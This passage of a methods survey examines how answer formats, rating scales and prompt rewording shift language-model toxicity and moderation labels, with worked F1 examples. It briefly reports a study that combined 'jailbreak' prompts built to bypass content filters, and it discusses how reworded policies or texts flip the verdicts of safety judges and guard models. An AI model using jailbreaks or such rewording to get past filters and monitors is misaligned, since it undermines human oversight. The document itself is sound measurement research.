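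This explanation doesn't fit the results perfectly. If ChatGPT had scored the comments as it did in the earlier study and the threshold had been 0.5, its macro F1 with 595 toxic comments could not have been higher than about 0.6, but Atreja and colleagues report 0.63 for score prompts. Either their prompts produced lower scores or their threshold was higher than 0.5. Publishing the raw scores, or just the number of comments flagged under each prompt, would settle this.

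Their general rule for reading scores accepts an answer if the scores for the different labels add up to within 0.01 of 1. That makes sense for sentiment, where the model gives a probability for each of five categories. But the toxicity prompts ask for a single number, and the rule would reject a score of 0.3. Since more than 99% of ChatGPT's toxicity scores passed, the researchers must have applied some other rule.

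The gold labels also differ, although both studies used the same collection. Li and colleagues count 803 toxic comments, while Atreja and colleagues count 595. The vote counts in the earlier paper don't explain the figure of 595, since 797 comments have at least three toxic votes and 438 have at least four.

This difference is large enough to change the scores. If ChatGPT kept its true- and false-positive rates from the second yes/no wording, but there were 595 toxic comments instead of about 800, its toxic-class F1 would fall from 0.61 to 0.53 and its macro F1 from 0.71 to 0.67. This happens to match what Atreja and colleagues report for ChatGPT's yes/no labels.

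But the gold labels probably don't explain why the order of the two formats reversed. When fewer comments are toxic, F1 tends to favor the prompt that flags less. In the earlier study, the score with a threshold of 0.9 flagged 27% of comments and the second yes/no wording flagged 42%, so having fewer toxic comments should have increased the score's advantage.

Asking for a score may still change how well a model distinguishes the classes. PaLM2's macro F1 fell by 0.06 when it was asked for scores, possibly because it ranked the comments less accurately. Checking this would require its precision and recall under each prompt or, better, the scores themselves.

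### Answers that fit neither format

Both studies left unusable answers out of their F-scores. This should make little difference if the texts that received those answers are like the others. It can inflate a prompt's score if the model tends to give noncommittal answers on borderline texts, because those are the ones it would most often get wrong.

Under their first wording, Li and colleagues marked an answer as uncertain when ChatGPT neither clearly said yes nor clearly said no. It might reply, for instance, that some people could find the comment offensive. This affected 149 comments for toxicity and 850 for offensiveness. F1 changes as follows if the uncertain answers count as no or as yes:

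| First wording | Uncertain answers left out | Counted as no | Counted as yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic F1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Offensive F1 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

For toxicity, the missing answers make little difference, and the second wording stays ahead at 0.61. For offensiveness, the first wording's lead of 0.06 shrinks to 0.01 or becomes a deficit of 0.08, so the published scores don't establish which wording works better for offensive comments. The missing answers could also at least partly explain the second wording's slightly lower d′, since it produced classifications for almost all the comments, including many for which the first wording produced no clear answer.

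In the later study, more than 99.5% of PaLM2's and ChatGPT's answers on toxicity were usable with either format, so non-compliant answers can't explain those models' results. For Falcon-7B, about 13% of answers were unusable with labels and 12% with scores. The abstract's statement that scores reduce compliance is mainly about tasks with more categories. When Falcon-7B judged how one tweet responds to another, a task with four categories, 72% of its answers were usable with labels and 17% with scores.

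Scores sometimes helped, too. PaLM2 often answered "negative" when the permitted labels were "very negative" and "somewhat negative", so only 77% of its sentiment labels were usable. Asking for scores instead made it evaluate each category separately, and 93% of its labels were usable.

The most extreme case is PaLM2 on the news task. When the prompt included definitions, the model gave a usable answer for less than 1% of the headlines, often because it refused to do the task. Its macro F1 was 0.53 with definitions and 0.54 without them, but the first score was calculated from only about ten of the 1,301 headlines per prompt.

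### Comparisons on newer models

Few studies directly compare a yes/no question with a numerical score on models from 2025 and 2026, and few of those report F1 for both. *What's in a Prompt?* (Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the 16-prompt study, adds GPT-4o and still concludes that asking for scores reduces accuracy for every model tested. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this evidence is only slightly more recent.

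The closest comparison on recent models is in Yue and Vance's study of news comments. On a sample of 60,668 comments, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered the main question, with its four lettered options, and also rated every comment from 0 to 100. For the ratings, Yue and Vance set the threshold so that each model flagged as many comments as the gold labels call toxic. F1 and d′ follow from their figures for flag rates, error rates and agreement:

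| | Flag rate | F1 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, four options | 22% | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Haiku, 0–100 rating | 7.5% | 0.36 | 1.3 |
| Sonnet, four options | 27% | 0.32 | 1.4 |
| Sonnet, 0–100 rating | 7.5% | 0.38 | 1.3 |

The ratings have a higher F1 for both models, but d′ is about the same. Judged by d′, the models recognized toxic comments equally well in both formats, and the ratings did better because of where the researchers put the threshold. This is the best evidence so far for the threshold explanation of the older disagreement, but the definition changed along with the format. The lettered question used the crowd raters' definitions, and the rating used Perspective's. The researchers also needed to know how many comments were toxic to set the threshold, and a team with unlabelled data would have to estimate that. Because only 7.5% of the comments were toxic, these F1 scores can't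 be compared with ChatGPT's in the older study.

The 0–100 rating has the clear advantage of offering more possible thresholds. With the lettered options, the only stricter choice is to count just "very toxic". Haiku then flags 0.9% of comments and finds 6% of the toxic ones, for an F1 of about 0.11. No combination of letters gives a flag rate near 7.5%, but a threshold on the rating can.

Most of the newer work on answer formats compares numerical scales with one another, as *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) does for toxicity and several other tasks. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* tests ten recent models with both numerical and binary questions, but on different tasks. The models rate toxicity on four numerical scales and answer a binary question about whether an exam answer is correct. For toxicity, the study reports how far the ratings are from the human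 average, not F1.

Researchers still turn scores into labels with fixed thresholds. *VoirDire* (2026) has a model rate comments from Civil Comments on a scale from 0 to 9 and splits the scale at its midpoint, 4.5. But its prompt describes a 4 as "noticeable harassment, repeated negativity, or coarse language", so a comment that fits this description counts as non-toxic, even though many people would answer yes if asked whether it was toxic. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) has a model grade the severity of harmful content from 0 to 7, merges the grades into four levels from 0 to 3 and, for its binary F1, counts every level above 0 as harmful. Either rule may suit the study's purpose, but the threshold alone could easily make a yes/no question appear more or less accurate than one of these scores.

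## Experiments that change the rating scale

Toxicity studies that ask a model for a numeric rating may use different scales, such as 0 to 1, 1 to 5 or −3 to 3. Two studies from October 2026 tested whether current models' ratings match across scales after conversion to a common range. They give quite different impressions of how much the scale matters, partly because they measured different things.

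### Sixteen scales for the same texts

Jo, Kim and Hee, in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five models score 5,000 comments from Civil Comments for toxicity, 5,000 film reviews for sentiment and 1,700 news sentences for political leaning. Each model used 16 scales, one for each combination of three choices. The scale allowed either any number in its range (continuous) or only whole numbers, it had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, and it was either signed (centered on zero, like −5 to 5) or unsigned (no negative numbers, like 0 to 10).

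To compare the scales, the researchers normalized every score to run from 0 to 1:

z = (r − a) / (b − a)

Here r is the model's score, and a and b are the lowest and highest points of the scale. A 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 and a 1 on a scale from −2 to 2 both become 0.75. They then took pairs of scales that differ in only one of the three choices. For N texts and two scales s and t, they calculated two measures:

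mean shift = (1/N) × Σ |z on scale s − z on scale t|

share recategorized = (number of texts whose category differs between s and t) / N

The categories are equal thirds of the normalized range. For toxicity, a score below 1/3 counts as not toxic, a score from 1/3 to 2/3 as moderately toxic, and a score above 2/3 as extremely toxic. A move from 0.30 to 0.36 therefore changes the category, but a much larger move from 0.70 to 0.95 doesn't.

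| What changed | Mean shift | Texts recategorized |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous or whole numbers | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Number of points | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Signed or unsigned | 0.085 | 20.3% |

These averages combine tasks with very different results. Depending on which choice changed, 8–10% of film reviews and 13–15% of news sentences switched category, compared with 29–40% of the comments scored for toxicity. Adding a rubric didn't help, even though the toxicity rubric described weak, middling and strong evidence of harassment, identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats. The averages for each type of change stayed within 0.7 percentage points of those without rubrics. More reasoning helped a little. In the three open models, the highest reasoning setting reduced the share of items that switched category by 2.6 percentage points when the sign changed, and by less for the other two choices.

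Some of this change is unavoidable, because a three-point scale has no score of 0.3 for a text that deserves one. If a perfectly consistent rater's continuous scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, rounding them to whole-number answers on a three-point scale would move them by 0.125 on average and recategorize 17% of the texts. Switching between continuous and whole-number answers on three-point scales actually moved the models' scores by 0.146 and recategorized about 19% of the texts, so rounding could account for most of that change. On a 21-point scale, rounding would move scores by only about 0.013 and recategorize under 2% of the texts, but the models' scores moved by 0.078 and about as many texts changed category as on the three-point scale.

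Random variation between runs could explain part of the remainder. The three open models ran at a fairly high temperature of 1.0, and Jo, Kim and Hee don't report how often a category changes when a model scores the same text twice on the same scale. Without that baseline, we can't separate the new scale's contribution to the 20% from that of random variation.

### Why negative numbers suit toxicity badly

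Sentiment and political leaning each have two opposite ends with a neutral point between them, so zero naturally represents neutral. Toxicity only runs from absent to strong. On a scale from −5 to 5, "not toxic" therefore has to be −5 and "moderately toxic" has to be 0, although zero normally means none.

People have trouble with such scales too. *Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991) reports a survey of about 1,000 German adults, who rated their success in life from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". On a scale from 0 to 10, 34% chose a number from 0 to 5. On a scale from −5 to 5 with the same labels, only 13% chose the equivalent numbers, −5 to 0. The likely reason is that "not at all successful" suggests a lack of success when it appears beside 0, but failure when it appears beside −5. Schwarz and colleagues therefore recommended scales that start at zero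 for measuring the intensity of a single quality.

The toxicity prompts of Jo, Kim and Hee stated that a comment without toxicity should get the lowest score. Even so, on continuous signed scales the models rated 47–52% of comments extremely toxic, compared with 12–22% on continuous unsigned scales. The researchers suggest that the models tended to treat zero as "not toxic". If a model did this every time, it would use only the upper half of the signed scale, and a comment with a normalized score of t on the unsigned scale would get

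z = 0.5 + t/2

on the signed one. A harmless comment would then look moderately toxic, and any comment with t above 1/3 would look extremely toxic.

The models seem to have treated zero as the bottom of the scale only some of the time. Doing so consistently would have recategorized every comment outside the top third of the unsigned scale, which is 78–88% of them, but changing the sign recategorized only about 40% of the toxicity comments on average. An inconsistent shift is worse than a consistent one, which a researcher can correct by moving the threshold.

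Negative numbers on a scale can also lower ratings. *Between two minds* (Bottoni and Aizpurua, 2025) asked more than 3,000 people in three countries to rate the impact of climate change from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive". Average ratings were closer to the negative end on the −5 to 5 scale than on the 0 to 10 scale. Negative numbers have an obvious meaning in that question, and people were more willing to use them.

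Signed scales also cause little trouble when a model grades the quality of answers. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, found that replacing a scale from 0 to 5 with one from −5 to 5 moved average scores by less than 2 points out of 100 on all six of their benchmarks. On a set of competition math problems, the average was about 70 and fell slightly with the change. It would have risen to around 85 if the model had given wrong answers a 0 instead of a −5 on the new scale. So models can use negative numbers properly when the bottom of the scale means something bad.

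### Agreement with human labels

Jo, Kim and Hee mostly compare the scales with one another, but an appendix compares the scores with human labels. The rank correlation (1 when two orderings match, 0 when they are unrelated) was 0.87 to 0.95 for sentiment, depending on the model, prompt and scale, but only 0.24 to 0.38 for toxicity. Raising every score by the same amount doesn't change a rank correlation, so a uniform shift can't explain the much lower correlations for toxicity.

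Part of the reason is probably that the Civil Comments labels count toxic votes, while the prompts asked how toxic a comment was. The same mismatch makes it hard to choose a scale by matching the human distribution. The human labels put 43% of the comments in the top third, much closer to the signed scales than to the unsigned ones, but this is a share of comments on which most raters agreed, and it isn't evidence that signed scales measure intensity better. (It is also a very high share for Civil Comments, where Yue and Vance counted 7.6% of comments as toxic, so this sample must contain far more toxic comments than the archive does.)

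Language models and people can agree much better on the order of comments when the human scores carefully measure degree. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used a hate-speech dataset in which people had answered ten questions about each comment, from whether it was respectful to whether it called for genocide. Their statistical model separates how hateful a comment is from how readily each rater gives a hateful answer. Scores built from nine language models' answers ranked the comments much as the human scores did, with a correlation of 0.92. But the language models had higher thresholds than people for calling a comment dehumanizing, violent or genocidal.

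### One hundred and twenty ways to ask for a rating

The second October study, Vaugrante and Hagendorff's *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, covers fewer scales and more models. It combined ten models, four scales and three prompt lengths, for 120 designs per rating task. The toxicity task used 521 sentences that another model, Grok 4.1, had written at several levels of toxicity. Fifteen people rated each sentence from 1 to 7, and the researchers converted all the models' ratings to that range.

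The researchers measured the average error per sentence and the bias, which is the model's average rating minus the human average. Bias can be near zero even when individual ratings are wrong, because ratings that are too high cancel ratings that are too low. Across the toxicity designs, the average size of the bias was 0.16 points, while the average error was 0.61 points.

| Toxicity scale | Average size of bias | Average error per sentence |
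|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.11 | 0.54 |

The signed scale was again the worst, and it again made sentences look too toxic. It was furthest off, by 0.76 points, with Claude Sonnet 5 and the shortest prompt. Changing only the scale moved bias by 0.19 points on average and by up to 0.93, or 15.5% of the range. Excluding the signed scale, the average change was 0.07 points and the maximum was 0.29.

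The two finest scales did slightly better than the 1–7 scale the human raters used. This may be another rounding effect. The average of fifteen ratings is usually a fraction, so a model that has to answer with a whole number from 1 to 7 can miss it by up to half a point even if it judges the sentence correctly.

Longer prompts reduced the error on the signed scale, which seems to contradict the finding that rubrics don't help. The difference may be that the longest prompts defined each number and included sentences with their correct scores, while the rubrics mostly described what toxicity looks like. A model that can already identify an insult may only need instructions on which number to assign it.

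Vaugrante and Hagendorff also report that the models' ratings were much closer to the human ratings than Perspective's, which were 0.82 points too low on average. This comparison is unfair to Perspective because the researchers rescaled its score, a probability, onto a severity scale. A classifier can rank sentences well and still do badly on this test.

### Rankings that change with the design

For each of the 12 combinations of scale and prompt length, Vaugrante and Hagendorff ranked the ten models by their agreement with the human ratings. Six models came first in at least one toxicity ranking. GLM-5.3 came first in four of those rankings and ninth in two others. Researchers who tested the models with only one of these designs could therefore rank a model first when others, using an equally sensible design, would rank it near the bottom.

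Nine of the ten models also had similar errors, between 0.56 and 0.65 points per sentence when averaged over the designs, so a small change in the ratings was enough to reorder them. The unstable rankings are good evidence that a single design can't identify the best of several similar models, but weak evidence that changing the scale would make a bad model look better than a good one. Prompt length also varied across the 12 rankings, so the scale isn't responsible for all of the reordering.

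### Two readings of the same evidence

Changing the rating scale, a detail most papers barely mention, can recategorize a third of the comments and change which model performs best. But nearly all of this effect seems to come from scales with negative numbers, which toxicity ratings don't need. Older evidence supports this interpretation. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* compared scales from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100 on six models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. The scores for its toxicity texts had an intraclass correlation of about 0.95, where 1 would mean identical normalized scores on all three scales.

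But unsigned scales aren't interchangeable either. In Jo, Kim and Hee's experiments, the models rated between 12% and 22% of comments extremely toxic, depending on which continuous unsigned scale they used. Someone using that share to report how much of a forum is extremely toxic could nearly double the figure by choosing a scale with a different range.

Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. Increases and decreases in ratings cancel out in the bias, but the share recategorized counts every text that crosses a line, however slightly its rating moved. The texts also differ, since both reassuring results come from machine-written sentences, many of them meant to be clearly toxic or clearly harmless, while Jo, Kim and Hee used real comments, which probably include more borderline cases.

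The right reading depends on what the scores are for. With an unsigned scale, the average toxicity of a large set of texts is probably safe to use. An F-score depends on which side of a threshold each text falls, so the recategorization results are more relevant to it, and they are a reason to worry even when the scale is unsigned.

### From a shifted score to an F-score

The appendix by Jo, Kim and Hee includes macro F1 for political leaning, with the normalized scores divided into left, center and right, although the main results of the two studies aren't F-scores. For a given model and prompt, the best of the 16 scales scored 0.09 to 0.23 higher than the worst. That is a large effect for a change in the scale's numbers alone, though comparing the best with the worst of 16 exaggerates the effect of a typical change. The labels are also crude, because they record the leaning of the news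 outlet, and a sentence from a left-wing paper may have no leaning.

On whole-number scales, macro F1 fell from 0.58 with 3 points to 0.48 with 21. The fixed cutoffs could explain this. On a 21-point scale, a model can give a slightly left-leaning sentence a score just below the midpoint, which still counts as center, whereas on a 3-point scale it has to choose between left and neutral.

For toxicity, an invented example shows what could happen. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 comments are toxic and a model gives them these normalized scores:

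| Score | Toxic comments | Other comments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 4 | 600 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 180 |
| 0.4 | 18 | 80 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 9 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 1 |

The scores cluster on a few values because real scores tend to. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) describes models' direct scores as "heaped". Models also seem to produce round numbers more often. When Kim and colleagues used a scale from 6 to 7, 16% of scores differed by more than 10 points out of 100 from those on their reference scale. With a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, 82% did. A model that gave the round number 7 instead of the maximum, 7.2, would lose 20 points.

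Now suppose that the researcher flags every comment with a score of at least 0.5, and that a new scale changes the scores in one of four ways:

| | Toxic flagged | Others flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 70 | 40 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| All scores 0.1 higher | 88 | 120 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| All scores 0.1 lower | 70 | 40 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Half 0.1 higher, half 0.1 lower | 79 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
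| Signed scale, only upper half used | 100 | 900 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

Raising every score by 0.1 moves the whole group at 0.4 up to the threshold, where comments are classified as toxic, and F1 falls by 0.10. Lowering every score by 0.1 doesn't change F1, because the group at 0.6 moves down to the threshold and is still classified as toxic. Neither the size nor the direction of a shift determines its effect on F1. If 300 of the 1,000 comments were toxic, with the same spread of scores within each class, raising every score by 0.1 would increase F1 from 0.78 to 0.80.

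When all the scores move together, the model ranks the comments exactly as before, and a threshold of 0.6 restores F1 to 0.67. A threshold of 0.75 does the same for the signed scale in the last row. In the fourth row, the scores rise for half of the comments in each group and fall for the other half. This changes the ranking, so no threshold can raise F1 above 0.61.

The mean shift can't distinguish these cases because it ignores direction. Bias includes direction but would miss most of the scrambling. A researcher would need the scores for individual texts to tell whether a new scale has damaged a model's ability to recognize toxicity or only moved its threshold.

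### The same accuracy with different errors

Vaugrante and Hagendorff found a clearer case of a moving threshold in a separate task without a rating scale. The same ten models judged whether answers to 600 difficult exam questions were right or wrong, given the correct answers. Average accuracy was 96.5% and barely changed with prompt length. However, leniency, the share of a model's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer, fell from 81% with the shortest prompts to 52% with the longest. The last two columns are calculated from their error counts, and each row covers 12,000 decisions.

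| Prompt | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 96.6% | about 330 | about 76 |
| Medium | 96.8% | about 283 | about 103 |
| Longest | 96.0% | about 249 | about 226 |

With the longest prompts, the models accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers but rejected three times as many right ones. The measured accuracy may be a little too high, because the gold label for most questions was the verdict that at least 90% of the designs shared, so a mistake that nearly all designs made would count as correct.

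The choice of model mattered even more. About 97% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were lenient, compared with 41% of GPT-5.6 Terra's. These differences affect the measured score of the system that wrote the exam answers. On average, the shortest prompts would overstate its share of right answers by about 2.1 percentage points and the longest by 0.2, even though both are almost equally accurate.

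## Experiments that reword the same instruction

Researchers know that changing a rating scale changes how they measure something, but many wouldn't think to mention replacing "Which label is best?" with "Select the best label" because it seems harmless. In the experiments below, researchers reworded instructions while trying to keep the task, the definition and the answer format the same, and then checked how many labels changed.

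### Early experiments

Wang and Chang (2022), in *Toxicity Detection with Generative Prompt-based Inference*, tried several yes/no questions on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. On one set of social media posts, asking about "intentional offensiveness or toxicity" gave a macro F1 of 0.55. Asking about "very hateful, aggressive, disrespectful language" gave 0.47, and a longer list of six adjectives gave 0.35. But the questions don't mean the same thing, since a post can be rude without being hateful. GPT-2 could also barely do the task, because random guessing would have scored 0.50. Giving every post the same answer scores about 0.33 on a balanced dataset, so the longest question may have pushed GPT-2 towards one answer.

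In *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) of the University of Southern California made much smaller changes to prompts for 11 tasks, including toxicity detection. Adding a single space to the start or end of the prompt changed more than 500 of ChatGPT's 11,000 answers. Accuracy fell only from 78.6% to 78.5% or 78.4%, so about as many answers became right as became wrong. Disagreement among human annotators only partly explained which answers changed, according to the university's summary of the study, *To “Howdy,” or Not to “Howdy,” That Is the Question* (Cohen, 2024).

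Some of those 500 changes may not have been caused by the space. Salinas and Morstatter set the temperature to 0 to make the answers repeatable, but that doesn't always work. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) found that three newer models changed 5–7% of their verdicts between identical runs at temperature 0.

### Twenty prompts for one task

Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 prompts that were meant to be equivalent, ten of them formal and ten conversational. The task was to sort 500 questions by the type of answer they call for: number, location, person, description, entity or abbreviation. Two models from 2024 did the sorting at a temperature of 0, with these accuracies:

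| | Worst prompt | Average | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.546 | 0.718 | 0.808 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.392 | 0.578 | 0.756 |

(These figures come from Liu's results table. The paper's introduction gives a range of 0.61 to 0.90, which doesn't match it.)

GPT-4o mini is more accurate than Llama on average, but a researcher who tested it with its worst prompt and Llama with its best would conclude the opposite. Writing the prompts formally wouldn't have solved the problem, because the formal prompts were only about 0.04 more accurate on average, and GPT-4o mini's accuracy still ranged from 0.628 to 0.808 among them.

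GPT-4o mini's best prompt began "Examine the meaning of the question and identify the type of answer". Its worst described someone asking the question and continued, "what kind of answer are they expecting". The two prompts mean roughly the same thing, but the second is more likely to get a conversational reply, such as "They want to know a date", which names none of the six categories. Liu doesn't report how often this happened, so parsing failures could explain some of the accuracy gap.

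Wording can also matter more than usual in this task because the sample prompts in the paper list the categories without defining them. In ordinary English a person is also an entity, so the boundaries between categories are unclear. The 26-point spread therefore shouldn't be applied directly to toxicity. Still, ChatGPT's toxicity flag rate fell by 17 points between the two yes/no wordings that Li and colleagues tried, so large effects aren't limited to vague categories.

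### Agreement between prompts

Accuracy and F1 can stay the same while many individual labels change. Pairwise agreement measures this directly:

agreement = (texts that get the same label under both prompts) / (all texts)

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 comments are toxic, and that two prompts produce these flags:

| | Both flag | Only the first flags | Only the second flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
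| Toxic comments | 45 | 15 | 15 | 25 |
| Other comments | 15 | 25 | 25 | 835 |

Each prompt catches 60 toxic comments and wrongly flags 40 others, so both have an F1 of 0.60. But they disagree on 80 comments, so a moderator who switched prompts would find 40 new comments among the 100 flagged.

The two prompts in this example agree on 92% of comments, but most of that agreement comes from harmless comments that neither prompt flags. Two prompts that each flagged 10% of comments at random would agree on 82%. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.56 here, the same as among the trained students in *Something Just Like TRuST*.

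Two prompts that differ in accuracy also cannot agree on every question. In Liu's test, GPT-4o mini's best and worst prompts must disagree on at least 26% of the questions. On average, pairs of its prompts agreed on about 71% of the questions.

Liu's second task was to rate 1,200 political statements on a six-grade scale from true to "pants on fire". The scores barely varied between prompts, and Liu concludes that wording matters less when a task relies on factual knowledge. The evidence for this is weak because the scoring gave partial credit for near misses. If the six grades are evenly spaced, a program that always answered "half true" would have scored 0.70, almost the same as Llama's average of 0.709.

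When Liu counted only identical labels, agreement between pairs of prompts ranged from 0.46 to 0.71, so even the pair that agreed most often disagreed on 29% of the statements. The low standard deviation of agreement, which Liu cites as a sign of stability, means only that most pairs disagreed by a similar amount.

### Did the rewording keep the meaning?

In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) tested five wordings of one question. A model read descriptions of two clothing businesses, A and B, and chose the one more likely to succeed. The researchers collected 20 answers per wording and compared the probabilities the model gave to A.

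The original question started with "From your viewpoint as an investor in this startup". Moving this phrase to the end shifted the probability by 8 to 28 percentage points, depending on which of the other four wordings was the baseline. Replacing "likely" with "probable" shifted it by about 3 points from the original, which could be due to chance.

But moving the phrase may have changed the meaning. "Succeed from your viewpoint as an investor" could mean "earn you a good return", which isn't quite the same as succeeding as a business. Another version replaced "this startup" with "it", leaving the reader to work out what "it" referred to. The clearest evidence of a fault is a less dramatic change. The probability shifted by 16.5 points when the question asked which business model had "the greater likelihood of success", and it's hard to see how that wording changes the meaning.

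Repeating the original prompt 100 times gave probabilities from 0.68 to 0.92. But an average of 20 answers should vary much less than a single answer, so the larger shifts are probably real. Camuffo and colleagues used the same two descriptions throughout, which is a bigger limitation because one pair of texts can't show how often such shifts would change labels across a dataset.

Changing synonyms and changing sentence structure have different effects, which is a reason to report each type of rewording separately. *Say It Another Way* (2025) found, in tests of social bias and general knowledge, that averaging over paraphrases often hid the effects of particular types of rewording.

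### Rewording a moderation policy

Few recent experiments reword a hate-speech prompt while taking care to preserve its meaning. Weng and colleagues ran the most careful test of a written safety policy, in which models judged whether transcripts of AI agents' actions were safe or unsafe. Three annotators compared each rewritten policy with the original on six points, including strictness, scope and exceptions. The researchers used a rewrite only if all three annotators agreed that none of the six had changed.

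They then counted how many verdicts changed and subtracted the number that changed when they reran the same prompt. A negative number means that the rewrite changed fewer verdicts than the rerun did.

| | New sentence structure | Synonyms | Exceptions moved to the front | Rerun variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 6.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 0.7% |
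| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | 6.3% |

Synonyms again had the smallest effect. Moving the exceptions had the largest effect for three of the five models, although Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the new order may make a different obligation more prominent. Gemini was the least stable and also returned many answers that the program couldn't parse. Counting those as changed verdicts would raise its average excess from 7.6% to 26.6%.

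Weng and colleagues also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change verdicts. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, almost always from unsafe to safe. For every model, the policy change altered at least three times as many verdicts as the most disruptive cosmetic change, so the paper exaggerates when it says the models react with "comparable strength" to real and cosmetic changes.

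GPT-5.6-sol, the only large frontier model in the test, changed its verdicts no more often when the instruction was reworded than when the same prompt was rerun. The paper still rates it "fragile", partly because 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear cases under equivalent rewrites. But half of the cases in the main dataset were clear and three of the five types of rewrite were equivalent, so about 30% of changes would fall into this group by chance. The 31% therefore looks like rerun variation.

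In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested smaller and older models on content moderation. Hu gave four models an instruction to flag unsafe content and a paraphrase of that instruction, keeping the answer options in the same order. One of the datasets contains 200 requests to AI systems, half of them harmful. The F1 and d′ values in the table were calculated from the published error rates, and each cell gives the result for the original instruction followed by the result for the paraphrase.

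| | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed | F1 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% → 45% | 21% → 24% | 0.64 → 0.69 | 0.3 → 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12% → 13% | 27% → 30% | 0.79 → 0.77 | 1.8 → 1.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25% → 30% | 12% → 7% | 0.83 → 0.83 | 1.8 → 2.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5% → 17% | 33% → 24% | 0.78 → 0.79 | 2.1 → 1.7 |

After the paraphrase, OLMo flagged harmless requests three times as often but also missed fewer harmful ones, so its F1 rose by only 0.01. With 100 requests in each class, differences in d′ below about 0.5 could easily be due to chance, so the table is better evidence of a shift in the operating point than of a change in discrimination.

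The effect on F1 can be much larger on other texts. When the task was to flag immoral actions, the paraphrase cut OLMo's miss rate from 80% to 50% and raised its F1 from 0.32 to 0.64. Qwen's and Gemma's error rates moved by at most five percentage points on all three datasets, so finding that a paraphrase is harmless for one model doesn't rule out a serious problem for another.

Hu also replaced the letters with "flag" and "do not flag", which was usually more disruptive than the paraphrase. This change switched whether a model mostly flagged too much or too little in four of 12 cases, compared with one of 12 for the paraphrase. With the new labels, OLMo went from missing 80% of immoral actions to wrongly flagging 73% of acceptable ones.

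Other results are more reassuring. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), models applied the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky, and 95–96% of their decisions stayed the same when the amount of detail in the instructions changed. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, no single choice about the prompt dominated the variation in hate-speech probabilities.

But when harmful content is rare, F1 can change a lot even if 95% of the labels stay the same. The model in the first worked example had an F1 of 0.60 on 1,000 comments. Changing 5% of its labels could lower F1 to 0.13 or raise it to 0.84, depending on which 50 labels changed.

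Some paraphrase tests of guard models reword the texts being judged. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) did this, and the labels changed for 36–75% of the texts that a model had confidently called unsafe. That is a serious weakness, but it doesn't show how the same models would respond to a reworded policy.

### Combining answers from several prompts

One remedy is to give the same model several prompts and take the majority answer. If three prompts are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority answer is right about 90% of the time. In practice, the errors are rarely independent, because the same model reads the same text each time.

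In Liu's question-sorting test, majority voting made the labels much more consistent. For GPT-4o mini, agreement averaged 0.71 between two single prompts and about 0.95 between the majority labels of two groups of ten prompts. Accuracy rose by about 9%, at ten times the cost. The 0.95 figure is probably too high, though, because if Liu drew the groups at random from the same 20 prompts, two groups would share five prompts on average.

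The gain from combining prompts depends on how different the prompts are and whether they produce usable answers. When Salinas and Morstatter combined prompts that differed by small changes, such as an added greeting, ChatGPT's accuracy was 78.7%, compared with 78.6% for the unchanged prompt. Combining different output formats gave 79.9%. They also combined four "jailbreaks", prompts meant to bypass a model's content filters. ChatGPT gave unusable answers to about 90% of requests under two of these, and the combined accuracy was 51.3%, compared with 67.1% for the best jailbreak alone.

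Voting helps even less if prompts differ only in their thresholds. Prompts A and B from the earlier example have thresholds of 1.12 and 2.15. If a third prompt has a threshold of 1.5, at least two of the three flag a comment exactly when its score is above 1.5, so the majority vote gives the same labels as the third prompt. Those labels have an F1 of about 0.68, compared with 0.58 for A and 0.69 for B. Voting protects the researcher from an extreme prompt here, but it doesn't improve discrimination. If most of the prompts flag too many comments, the majority vote will too.

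The number of votes can be more useful than the majority label. A comment flagged under nine of ten prompts is probably more toxic than one flagged under three, so a researcher can adjust how many votes a positive label requires, even when the model answers only yes or no.

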